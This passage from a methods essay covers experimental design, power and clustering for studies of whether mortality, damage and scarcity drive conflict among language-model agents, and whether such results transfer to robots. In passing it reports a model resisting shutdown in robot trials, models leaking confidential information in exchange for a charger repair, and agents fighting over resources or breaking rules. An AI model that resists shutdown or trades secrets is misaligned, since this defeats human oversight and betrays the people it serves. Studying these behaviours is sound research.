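| | Plenty of food | Too little food | Effect of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invulnerable agents | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Vulnerable agents | 10 | 40 | 30 |
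| Effect of vulnerability | 5 | 30 | |

A factor's main effect is its average effect across the levels of the other factors. This is (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5 points for vulnerability and also 17.5 points for scarcity. The interaction is the difference between the effects of vulnerability at the two levels of scarcity, 30 − 5 = 25 points.

In the full table, the rate rises by 35 points, from 5% to 40%, with 5 points due to vulnerability alone, 5 to scarcity alone and 25 to the combination. An experimenter who tested only hungry agents would find a 30-point difference and attribute all of it to the body. That figure is correct for hungry agents, but 25 of the points appear only when vulnerability and scarcity occur together. Another experimenter, who tested only vulnerable agents, could likewise attribute 30 points to scarcity. Their two effects would add up to 60 points because both include the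 25 from the combination.

The main effect of 17.5 points can also mislead, because no group of agents in the table shows an effect of that size. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, ask medical researchers to state whether they want to know a treatment's effect with or without the other treatment. They couldn't find a good published example, so they adapted two trials. Researchers studying embodiment should be equally specific, for instance by asking how vulnerability affects conflict when food is short.

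Crossing two factors means testing every level of one at every level of the other. Before the controlled runs described earlier, Pasichnyk made thirteen runs in which both upkeep (0 to 15 units per turn) and the number of food and token sources varied. He calls these runs confounded. His later runs kept the supply constant, which removed the confound but couldn't show whether upkeep matters more when sources are scarce than when they are plentiful. A crossed design would have shown both the effect of upkeep and whether that effect depends on supply.

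Whether two factors interact can also depend on the scale. Vulnerability doubles the attack rate when food is plentiful. If it also doubled the rate under scarcity, the last cell would hold 20%, which is no interaction on a ratio scale but a 5-point interaction on a difference scale. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, analyse yes-or-no outcomes on both of these scales and on a third that uses odds. Without an interaction, the last cell would hold 15% on the difference scale, 20% on the ratio scale and about 19% on the odds scale. The invented 40% is far above all three, so it is an interaction on any of them. With a result of 20%, the answer would depend on the scale, which the experimenter should have chosen in advance.

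### Five factors in 32 cells or 16

The earlier sections suggest at least five factors worth crossing.

| Factor | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| A: mortality | After three hits an agent stands still for 40 steps and returns with nothing left to earn | After three hits an agent never acts again |
| B: damage | A hit costs points | A hit costs the same points, and one move in four fails until the agent repairs itself |
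| C: scarcity | Food for everyone | Food for half of the agents |
| D: persistent identity | New random labels before each meeting | The same labels throughout |
| E: bodily wording | "Account balance" | "Life energy" |

Five factors at two levels each give 2⁵ = 32 cells. As *Fractional factorial designs* explains, a full design estimates 32 quantities: one overall average, 5 main effects, 10 two-factor interactions, 10 three-factor interactions, 5 four-factor interactions and 1 five-factor interaction. Researchers often want only the average, the main effects and the two-factor interactions, which total 16. A half fraction estimates these from 16 cells.

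Engineers write the usual half fraction as *I* = *ABCDE*. Each factor counts as +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, and the experimenter keeps the cells in which the five numbers multiply to +1. These are the 5 + 10 + 1 = 16 cells with one, three or five factors on, and each factor is on in eight of them.

Dropping half the cells makes some effects impossible to tell apart. In the remaining cells, mortality is on when an even number of the other four factors (damage, scarcity, identity and wording) are on, and off when an odd number are. If those four had a joint effect that followed the same odd-even pattern, the experimenter would mistake it for an effect of mortality. Effects that depend on four factors at once are probably small, so this risk seems acceptable.

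The estimates of two-factor interactions are less reliable. In every remaining cell, *A* × *C* equals *B* × *D* × *E*, so the design can't distinguish the interaction between mortality and scarcity from the joint effect of damage, identity and wording. That joint effect may well exist. An injury, a neighbour the agent recognises as the culprit and a prompt full of bodily language together supply the elements of a revenge story, and a language model might fight only when all three are present.

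Suppose this combination adds attacks in 20 of every 100 episodes, while mortality and scarcity have no joint effect. The half fraction would then show a 10-point interaction between mortality and scarcity. An experimenter would probably report that mortal agents fight when they are hungry, although the agents were retaliating for earlier harm.

The half fraction also leaves out the cell with every factor off. The other half, which contains the cells with zero, two or four factors on, includes that baseline but mixes up the same effects with the signs reversed. Running both halves separates all the effects.

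Collins, Dziak and Li (2009), in *Design of Experiments with Multiple Independent Variables*, treat the choice between complete and reduced designs as a matter of managing resources. For software, this favours the complete design. About 590 episodes give an equally precise estimate of a main effect whether they are spread over all 32 cells or the 16 in a half fraction. The half fraction saves only the work of writing and checking 16 more versions of the game, and a program can generate many of those.

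Testing only two levels of a factor can also miss an effect if the levels are badly chosen. In the simulation by Bejjani and colleagues, halving attack damage to 5 points sharply reduced attacks, but a further cut to 2.5 points made much less difference. Someone who compared only 5 with 2.5 might have concluded that attack damage hardly matters. A few pilot runs at several levels would show which two to use.

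### Measuring conflict when some agents can't be hurt

The outcomes have to be defined in every cell of the design, so experimenters must decide what counts as an attack on an agent that cannot be injured.

An action is an attack if it takes something from its target under the rules, such as points, access or turns. In the cells without damage, a hit still takes the same number of points from the target. Otherwise firing would waste a turn, and if agents stopped firing, that would show only that they had noticed this. The experimenter should count attempts as well as hits, because damaged agents miss more often.

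| Outcome | How to count it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per opportunity | Attack attempts, divided by the decisions an agent made with a target in range | Deaths reduce the number of targets |
| Unprovoked first attack | Whether any agent in the episode attacks another that has not attacked, threatened or blocked it | Someone has to decide which messages are threats |
| Value destroyed | Points that victims lose, minus points that attackers gain, plus any penalties the attackers pay | Points may not capture everything an agent loses by dying |
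| Retaliation | Attacks on an earlier attacker, divided by the victims' chances to hit back | A victim that dies at once has no chance |
| Sharing | Gifts, divided by the decisions at which one agent had something to give and another needed it | Giving may cost a well-supplied agent almost nothing |

The unprovoked first attack is the best main outcome. It comes before death, damage and grudges have changed which agents are left and what they remember, and it can be recorded as a single yes or no per episode. Retaliation can be measured only if victims survive for a while, so the design above requires three hits to put an agent out of action. It can't be measured in the matched game that ends all attacks after the first success.

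Measuring the value destroyed distinguishes theft from waste. An attacker that takes 20 points and loses 5 as a penalty has destroyed 5 points, while two agents that each spend 10 points fighting over nothing have destroyed 20. Two cells could have the same attack rate and very different losses.

Experiments should record sharing as well as attacks, because a change in one may come with a change in the other. In a larger simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, sharing and attacking by Gemini-2.5-Flash agents were inversely correlated. Counting both would also distinguish agents that only share from those that do neither and those that do both.

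#### Unequal chances to attack

Bodily rules change how often agents have anyone to attack. In another invented example, immortal agents make 200 attacks in 4,000 opportunities. Mortal agents have only 1,200 opportunities, because many of their neighbours are dead, and make 120 attacks. Mortality has cut the number of attacks by 40% but doubled the rate per opportunity, from 5% to 10%.

The change can go the other way. When Bejjani and colleagues weakened attacks, the populations grew, so each agent may have had more potential targets.

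The attack rate also depends on what counts as an opportunity to attack. The attacks that Moroni and colleagues recorded amount to about 1.2% of opportunities if every adjacent neighbour at every step counts as one, but 7.6% if every decision an agent made with a neighbour beside it counts as one.

Mortal agents may respond to danger peacefully by keeping their distance, and dividing attacks by opportunities would hide this. The agents that still come close may also be the boldest, so their high attack rate could reflect which agents are left in the comparison rather than the effect of mortality.

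An experimenter can avoid both problems by making the opportunities equal. Every episode could start with the agents side by side, and the main outcome could be what they do within a fixed number of decisions, before any agent can die. The agents can then move freely. For that later part, the experimenter should report the number of opportunities and the attack rate separately, or use a statistical model that includes the number of opportunities. Such a model adjusts for unequal opportunities but can't fully correct for which agents chose to take them.

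### How many episodes are enough?

Suppose 20% of episodes with immortal agents contain an unprovoked first attack, and mortality raises this to 30%. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula for the number of episodes on each side is

*n* = [1.96 √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.842 √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 293.2,

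where 0.25 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.842 come from the 5% and the 80%. Rounding up gives 294 episodes per side and 588 in all. Spread over 16 cells, that is about 37 per cell. The same episodes serve all five factors, because each factor is on in half of the cells.

Mohammadi and Yavari ran each combination of model, experiment and resource level ten times. They counted forbidden actions, which gives more information than a yes or no per run. If an experimenter recorded only whether each run contained an attack, ten runs per condition would be enough to reliably detect only a difference as large as attacks in 20% of runs under one condition and 80% under the other.

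The number of episodes required also depends on the overall level of violence. If bodily wording raised the rates from 20% and 30% to 45% and 55%, detecting the same 10-point difference would take 392 episodes per side. If it pushed both rates close to 100%, no number of episodes would help. Walter and Belo similarly note that in a factorial trial the effectiveness of one treatment changes the chance of detecting the other's effect. Experimenters should therefore use pilot runs to find a baseline that leaves room for attacks to become more or less frequent.

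#### Interactions cost more

A main effect is the difference in average outcome between two halves of the episodes. An interaction is the difference between two such differences, each estimated from half of the data, so its standard error is twice that of a main effect. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, detecting a 10-point interaction takes about four times as many episodes as detecting a 10-point main effect, or 2,352 in total (147 in each of 16 cells).

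Interactions are often smaller than main effects. An interaction as large as the main effect needs four times the sample, and halving its size quadruples the number again. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) takes its title from this half-size case, which here would require about 9,400 episodes. The sample sizes in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* follow the same rule, rising from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624 each time the interaction is halved.

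*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* points out that the size of interaction to expect depends on its shape. Suppose a body raises conflict by 10 points when food is scarce. If it lowers conflict by 10 points when food is plentiful, the interaction is 20 points and a two-by-two experiment needs about 590 episodes. If it has no effect when food is plentiful, the interaction is 10 points and the experiment needs about 2,350 episodes. If it still raises conflict by 3 points when food is plentiful, which is perhaps the most likely case, the interaction is 7 points and the experiment needs 4,800 episodes.

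The size of an interaction also depends on a convention. Some analysts halve the difference between the differences, which would turn the 25 points in the first table into 12.5. *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) shows that such choices change the reported size and standard errors. The size of a published interaction is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which convention they used.

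One-sided studies are tempting partly because of these numbers. With the invented rates in the first table, detecting the 30-point difference among hungry agents takes 32 episodes per side, while detecting the 5-point difference among well-fed agents takes 435 per side. Detecting the 25-point interaction takes 59 episodes per cell, or 236 in all, which is feasible only because the interaction is so large.

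Comparing the significance of separate results under scarcity and plenty does not show whether the effect of embodiment depends on food supply. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, warns against concluding that an interaction exists because one effect is significant and the other isn't. Suppose each cell has 100 episodes, and giving agents bodies raises the number of episodes with attacks from 20 to 34 under scarcity (*p* ≈ 0.03) and from 10 to 18 with plenty of food (*p* ≈ 0.10). The two effects differ by only 6 percentage points, and a direct test of that difference gives *p* ≈ 0.45, so these results don't show that bodies matter only when food is short.

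Five main effects and ten two-factor interactions also require 15 tests. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The experimenter should name one or two main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as leads to follow up. Kahan and colleagues say that one trial generally can't test both main effects and interactions well, because a trial just large enough for main effects is too small for interactions.

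### Episodes, agents and models

The 294 on each side are independent episodes. Agents within an episode react to each other, so one attack can set off several more. If each episode has *m* agents and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, a researcher who counts agents as separate evidence needs more of them by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With ten agents per episode and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 294 agents from about 30 episodes would provide only as much information as 105 independent agents.

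Small correlations within groups matter when the groups are large. Moroni and colleagues tested whether agents attacked more often when attacking would pay, using 376,419 opportunities to attack from 135 runs. They treated each opportunity as independent evidence and obtained a *p*-value of about 4 × 10⁻²⁷. But each run supplied about 2,800 opportunities, many of which may have involved the same two neighbours, and all the agents in a run had the same range of vision and the same upkeep.

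With a correlation of only 0.01, the factor would be about 29. If the comparison had been between whole runs, as it would be for mortality, the same test statistic would then give a *p*-value of about 0.045. The actual comparison is safer because profitable and unprofitable opportunities occurred within the same runs.

Kahan and colleagues cite a trial of treatments for shoulder pain that increased its sample from 688 to 704 because patients of the same physiotherapist might have similar results. The researchers assumed a correlation of 0.001 between these patients' results. Agents that watch each other fight are likely to be far more alike than patients who see the same therapist.

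Separate episodes can also fail to be independent. A language model has a temperature setting that controls how random its output is. With no randomness and the same starting position, 294 episodes could all be identical. Mohammadi and Yavari chose a low temperature of 0.3 for consistency, and Pasichnyk used the same random seed throughout his controlled sweep. Such choices make runs easier to compare, but they leave open whether the result holds on another map. It would be better to draw many starting positions and use each one in every cell.

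Thousands of episodes with one model and one prompt are evidence only about that model and prompt. Moroni and colleagues acknowledge that their model, prompt structure and memory length could each have affected the behaviour they observed. Suppose the true effect of a body averages 10 points but varies between models with a standard deviation of 10. With five models and unlimited episodes, the 95% interval for the average is still about 12 points either way, so it includes zero. With ten models it is about 7 points either way. Several versions from one developer probably provide less evidence than the same number from different developers, because they share much of their training. The same reasoning applies to prompts, so each cell needs several paraphrases of its prompt.

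### Reading the results

If mortal and immortal agents attack equally often, either mortality made no difference or the agents never took it into account. Several checks can help tell these apart:

- The interval has to be narrow. With 294 episodes per side and a 20% attack rate in both, the 95% interval is about 6.5 points either way. This rules out a 10-point effect but not a 5-point one.
- The agents have to know the rule. The experimenter can question copies of the agents just before they act.
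- The rule has to matter to them when nobody else is involved. An agent that understands death should give up a few points to avoid a trap that would end its earnings, and one that understands damage should repair itself when repair pays.
- The attack rate has to respond to changes in the gain from an attack. If it doesn't, a flat result for mortality means nothing.

The last table assumes that the stakes are equal in all cells and that the intervals are narrow enough to support each pattern.

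| Pattern | Hypothesis it supports | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality or damage raises first attacks at every level of food and with both wordings | A body supplies a motive of its own | Whether the extra attacks remain when the agent is vulnerable and its partner isn't |
| Scarcity raises first attacks equally with and without a body, and the body adds nothing | Almost any goal supplies the motive | Whether the body has an effect when it is free to change the stakes |
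| A body raises first attacks only when food is short | Vulnerability and scarcity cause conflict together | Whether a joint effect of other factors could produce the same pattern, if the design was a half fraction |
| Bodily wording raises first attacks whether or not a rule enforces it | The model is responding to the description | Whether other bodily paraphrases have the same effect |
| Persistent identity raises retaliation but not first attacks | Grudges prolong fights that have other causes | Whether victims had equal chances to hit back |
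| A body lowers first attacks and raises sharing, even when nobody can retaliate | Shared vulnerability supports care | Whether sharing cost the giver anything |
| A body lowers first attacks but leaves sharing unchanged | Fear of retaliation | Whether attacks return when retaliation is impossible |
| No difference, and the agents pass every check | A body has little or no effect on conflict in this setting | Whether the result holds for other models |
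| No difference, and the agents ignore the trap or don't know the rule | None, because the manipulation failed | Whether a clearer description of the rule changes their behaviour |
| No difference, and attacks don't respond to a larger gain either | None, because the game can't detect a change | Whether nearly all or almost none of the episodes contain an attack |

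## Do findings from language models and simulated bodies carry over to physical machines?

Every design so far runs in software. The agent without a body is a language model that learned from text written by people who have bodies, and the other agent's body is a few rules in a program. Either fact could limit what a well-matched experiment shows about physical machines.

### A bodiless agent with human habits

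Even when an experimenter switches off hunger and death in a game, a language model agent may act like people who starved, panicked or took revenge, because its training text includes many accounts of them.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a wheeled office robot at the company Andon Labs. Early in the project, the robot's charging dock failed while its battery was running down, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept trying to dock. The model then wrote pages of text that quoted the computer HAL from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, diagnosed itself with "docking anxiety" and included song lyrics about the failed attempts.

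The model had received only a battery reading of 19%, some error messages and a repeated instruction to dock. The film and the therapy notes came from its training text. The team couldn't reproduce the episode with newer models, and Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure. So the tendency varies between versions, and one episode with no rival present can't show how the tendency would affect a fight.

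Human motives can distort an experiment in either direction. The figures below are invented and show how many runs in 100 contain an attack.

| Situation | Language model, no bodily rule | Language model, bodily rule | Agent without human text, no bodily rule | Agent without human text, bodily rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts out survival motives whatever the rules | 30 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
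| The bodily rule prompts the model to continue a survival story | 10 | 30 | 5 | 5 |

An experimenter who tests only language models sees only their two columns. In the top row, those columns show no effect, although the same rule adds 20 attacks among agents that never absorbed human motives. In the bottom row, they show an effect of 20 attacks, although the rule does nothing to agents that haven't learned the stories. Neutral wording reduces this problem but can't remove it, because a model may associate even a plain statement that an agent "takes no further turns" with death.

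Language models may behave as they do because of their training text, and how much this matters depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to give its language-model agents limited batteries needs to know how those agents behave, including any behavior they learned from text. The problem is more serious for claims about bodies in general. Anthropic's three agents fought over a server even though they couldn't starve or die, but a critic could reply that they had learned rivalry from people. The results from Gathering address much of this objection, because its agents learned to fire at each other without training on any text.

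### Taking the human text away

Training agents from scratch, as in the studies of Gathering and of homeostatic agents, is the most direct remedy. But nobody seems to have published a study that counts attacks by such agents when they differ only in whether they can die. These agents also can't negotiate in words or reason about an unfamiliar rule, so their results may not predict what a language model would do.

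Experiments could also compare a model before and after assistant training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful chatbot. This stage often teaches models to avoid harm, which could hide an effect of a bodily rule that might show up in a model tested earlier. However, the earlier model was trained on just as much human writing, so the comparison measures what assistant training adds but doesn't remove the human motives learned from that writing.

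In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both assistant training and the remaining remedy, filtering the training text. They trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text and asked each one to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. The undesirable action usually offered a general advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

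| Training text | Undesirable choices before assistant training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% |

Removing what people had written about AI lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, and by 18 percentage points on a separate set of questions. A model that guessed would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence that it had any settled inclination. The drop to 31% is better evidence that the text affects a model's answers.

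Assistant training, combined with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, lowered the ordinary model's rate of undesirable choices to 34%. The model trained on extra stories of badly behaved AI made the most undesirable choices before assistant training, but fewer than the ordinary model afterwards. An experimenter therefore can't assume that assistant training lowers every model's rate by the same amount.

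Tice and colleagues removed text about AI, which made up about 9% of the documents. Nobody seems to have trained a model on text without human hunger, fear and revenge, which would be much harder because these themes run through history, news, medicine and fiction. A model trained without them would also learn less about other agents, and might attack less often for that reason alone.

Adding text may be more practical. Tice and colleagues found that additions in the last 10% of a model's basic training produced most of the effect. An experimenter could make two copies of a partly trained model, then train one on extra stories in which machines fight to stay on and the other on stories in which they stop without protest. If a bodily rule raised attacks in the first copy but not the second, its effect would depend on the stories. This wouldn't produce an agent without human motives, but it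 would show how much the results depend on them.

### What a simulated body leaves out

A program can simulate most of the ways physical machines fail, but simulated failures differ from real ones in ways relevant to conflict.

| Property | In a simulation | On a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wear | A rule weakens a motor by a set amount | Parts weaken unevenly, and the robot may have no sensor that detects it |
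| Battery limits | A counter falls by a fixed number each turn | Drain depends on the load, and the charger can fail |
| Delay | The world can wait while the model thinks | The world keeps moving |
| Irreversible damage | The next run starts with an intact agent | A broken part stays broken until someone replaces it |
| Cost of repair | The agent pays points | People pay money and spend time |

The last row shows that a physical body doesn't automatically give its controller a reason to protect it. If a robot breaks its arm and a technician fixes it overnight, the language model controlling the robot loses nothing unless the repair delays its task or someone tells it about the damage. A simulated agent that pays for its own repairs may have more to lose than a real robot.

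A language model receives a physical battery's charge as a number in its input, just as it does with a simulated battery. In *BT-Agent*, Hübel, Lilja and colleagues (2026) gave a real four-legged robot a false reading of 9% charge. The robot's software blocked it from travelling, and the language model reported the problem and abandoned its task. Experimenters can use false readings to change a robot's apparent needs between runs without draining its battery.

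Delay is harder to imitate. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues paused their simulator while a model chose its next movement. Steering a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. According to *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was also slow on larger tasks, averaging 28 minutes per episode on one benchmark and taking up to about 20 minutes on some real tasks.

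If a simulated fight pauses while each agent decides, the agent has unlimited time to answer a threat. A real robot that moves first may block the other before it can respond, so slow responses could encourage striking first. Robots can reduce this danger with local checks that don't involve the language model. In nine tests by Hübel and colleagues, such checks took a median of 19 milliseconds to issue the command to stop a moving robot. In the tests where the model then chose another action, it took 3.2 to 3.9 seconds to do so. A robot's behavior in those first seconds is therefore evidence about its safety software rather than its model's motives.

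Irreversible damage can also distort the data. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that its researchers stopped their real-robot tests of GPT-6 Astra after it repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which broke hardware. They describe the remaining trials as a selective sample. An experiment on conflict would have the same problem if researchers stopped runs whenever a fight became rough, because the most violent runs would have no result.

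### The same model in several worlds

In Butter-Bench, Sharrock and colleagues tested language models on a real robot but had no text or simulated version for comparison. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the trials, while people who steered the same robot remotely completed 95%. The researchers also ran down the battery, led models to believe that the charger was broken and offered to repair it in return for confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the laptop screen, though it may not have understood that the contents were secret. GPT-5 withheld the picture but revealed where the laptop was. The researchers did not make the same requests with a full battery, so the results can't show whether the low charge influenced either model.

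Hübel and colleagues ran the same small model in text, in a simulated home and on a robot. They compared text with simulation on 39 household tasks, running each task three times with each of four ways of connecting the model to its tools, for 468 pairs of runs. The agents succeeded in 293 of the text runs and 188 of the simulated ones. Only 168 (57%) of the runs that succeeded in text also succeeded in simulation.

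Failures of vision and movement explain part of the gap, but the agents' decisions changed too. On one task with a missing object, the agent in text searched until it ran out of time, while the simulated agent reported that the object wasn't there. The real robot was tested on five other tasks and completed 11 of 15 trials, so its success rate can't be compared with the other two.

Results from simulation and reality agreed more closely in *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 16 manipulation tasks three times with a real robot and three times in a carefully matched simulation. The number of successes was identical for ten tasks and differed by one for the other six. But four of those ten were the hardest tasks, which Astra never completed in either setting, and three attempts per task are too few to reveal any but large differences.

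These studies measure how well agents perform tasks alone. Palisade Research's *shutdown resistance on robots* comes closer to studying conflict between agents. It reports that a model acted to avoid being switched off in 52 of 100 simulated trials and 3 of 10 physical ones. There were too few physical trials to show whether the rates differ. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which rival language-model agents face the same decision in text, in simulation and on robots.

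Physical robots have come into conflict when controlled by agents trained from scratch. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), two teams of robot vehicles built structures from blocks and ramps, with enough material for only one team to finish. A robot drove into the other team's area and held up a block to obstruct the builders, and this tactic appeared in the training simulator, in a more realistic simulator and on a real floor. The study also shows a robot taking a block from the opponents' structure.

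The robots had no hunger and couldn't die, and one team's win was the other's loss, so incompatible goals are enough to explain the blocking. The robots had also learned their tactics in simulation, so their behaviour on the real floor shows that a learned tactic can carry over to physical machines. It can't show whether having a physical body made them more or less hostile. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the robots blocked.

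The results show how timing alone can change a contest. In the training simulator, all robots finished their moves together, but real robots take longer over some moves than others. With the basic training method, one team or the other completed its structure in about 73% of runs in the training simulator and 43% in the realistic one. Adding random failures and situations from the realistic simulator to the training raised the 43% figure to 67%.

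### The case for simulation and the case against

Simulation gives experimenters control they can't get in a physical laboratory. Every run can start from the same position, and agents don't need repairs after a fight. Simulation is also fast. With the same model, Hübel and colleagues completed 950 episodes an hour in text and 87 in simulation. At those speeds, the 588 episodes needed to detect a rise in attacks from 20% to 30% would take about 37 minutes in text and under seven hours in simulation. If each robot run took 15 minutes, 588 runs would take 147 hours, plus time for charging and repairs.

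Experience in simulation can also help a model control a physical machine. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), a robot had to press a lift button. Giving the model a record of its simulated attempts cut its average time on the real robot by about half, though the researchers ran only 12 real trials.

The main argument against simulation is that its errors can look like findings. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) compared five robot-control models in a popular simulator and on a real robot. The simulated and real rankings correlated at 0.40 at first, and at 0.97 after the researchers fixed faults in how the simulator handled contact between objects. Four of the models succeeded in 20 to 24 of 30 real trials, so their true order is uncertain. Even so, contact faults could easily affect simulated conflict, since blocking, pushing and hitting all depend on contact.

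Real robots introduce their own errors. In one run by Berman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly judged that a small bin was out of its robot's way, and the robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. If the bin had been another robot, an observer might have recorded the collision as an attack. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door.

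On balance, simulation is better for estimating how much a bodily rule changes an agent's choices, because the estimate needs hundreds of runs. To check whether the agent still makes those choices when its sensors err and the world keeps changing while it decides, robots are better.

### One charger in three worlds

Suppose two wheeled delivery robots share one charger. Both are low on charge, and whichever charges second will finish its deliveries late. A language model controls one robot and a script controls the other. The model can wait, ask for a turn or give up its turn. It can also park across the charger so that the other robot can't use it, which is conflict but damages nothing.

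In both arms of the experiment, a robot that runs out of charge loses its remaining points. In one arm, it also stops, and nobody ever restarts it or its agent. In the other, it keeps driving. A real robot can do this if the charge is a number in its software and its actual battery stays charged.

| Step | Source of the model's information | What follows its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A program states the charge levels and positions | The program states the result |
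| Simulation | Simulated sensors | Simulated robots drive while time runs on |
| Robot | Real sensors | Real robots drive |

The model, instructions, available actions and scoring stay the same throughout. If the model also received identical text at every step, its first choice could differ only by chance. The experimenter should run that version first to check the equipment, then let the sensors supply the information. That information should still arrive in the same format, because Berman and colleagues found that replacing camera images with descriptions helped older Claude models and slightly hurt newer ones.

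A comparison between simulated agents and physical machines also has to measure their choices at the same stage. In one of Mohammadi and Yavari's text simulations, on turn 4 an agent was still planning to coordinate use of the shared battery. On turn 7 the battery was empty, and all four agents moved to the forbidden grid at once. An observer who stopped at turn 4 would have called the agents cooperative.

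The experimenter would compare simulation and robot runs by how much the stopping rule changes the share in which the model chooses to block the charger. With 39 robot runs in each condition, they could reliably detect a rise from 20% to 50%. The estimated change would still have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so they could confirm a large effect but couldn't show that it was the same size as in simulation.

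Some differences between the steps would remain:

- Safety software or a human operator may stop the robot before it reaches the dock. The experimenter should therefore record the model's choice before the robot moves.
- A real robot may block the charger by accident. The recorded choice separates this from a deliberate blockade.
- Motors and wheels wear out between runs, so the experimenter should run the two arms in random order.
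- People stand near real robots, and a model that sees them may expect them to intervene.

The model would also have been trained on the same human text in all three steps. If the stopping rule had a similar effect in each, stories about survival in that text could still be the reason. Agents trained from scratch, without that text, could perform the same charger task, and Zhao and colleagues have already transferred such agents from simulation to robots on a real floor.
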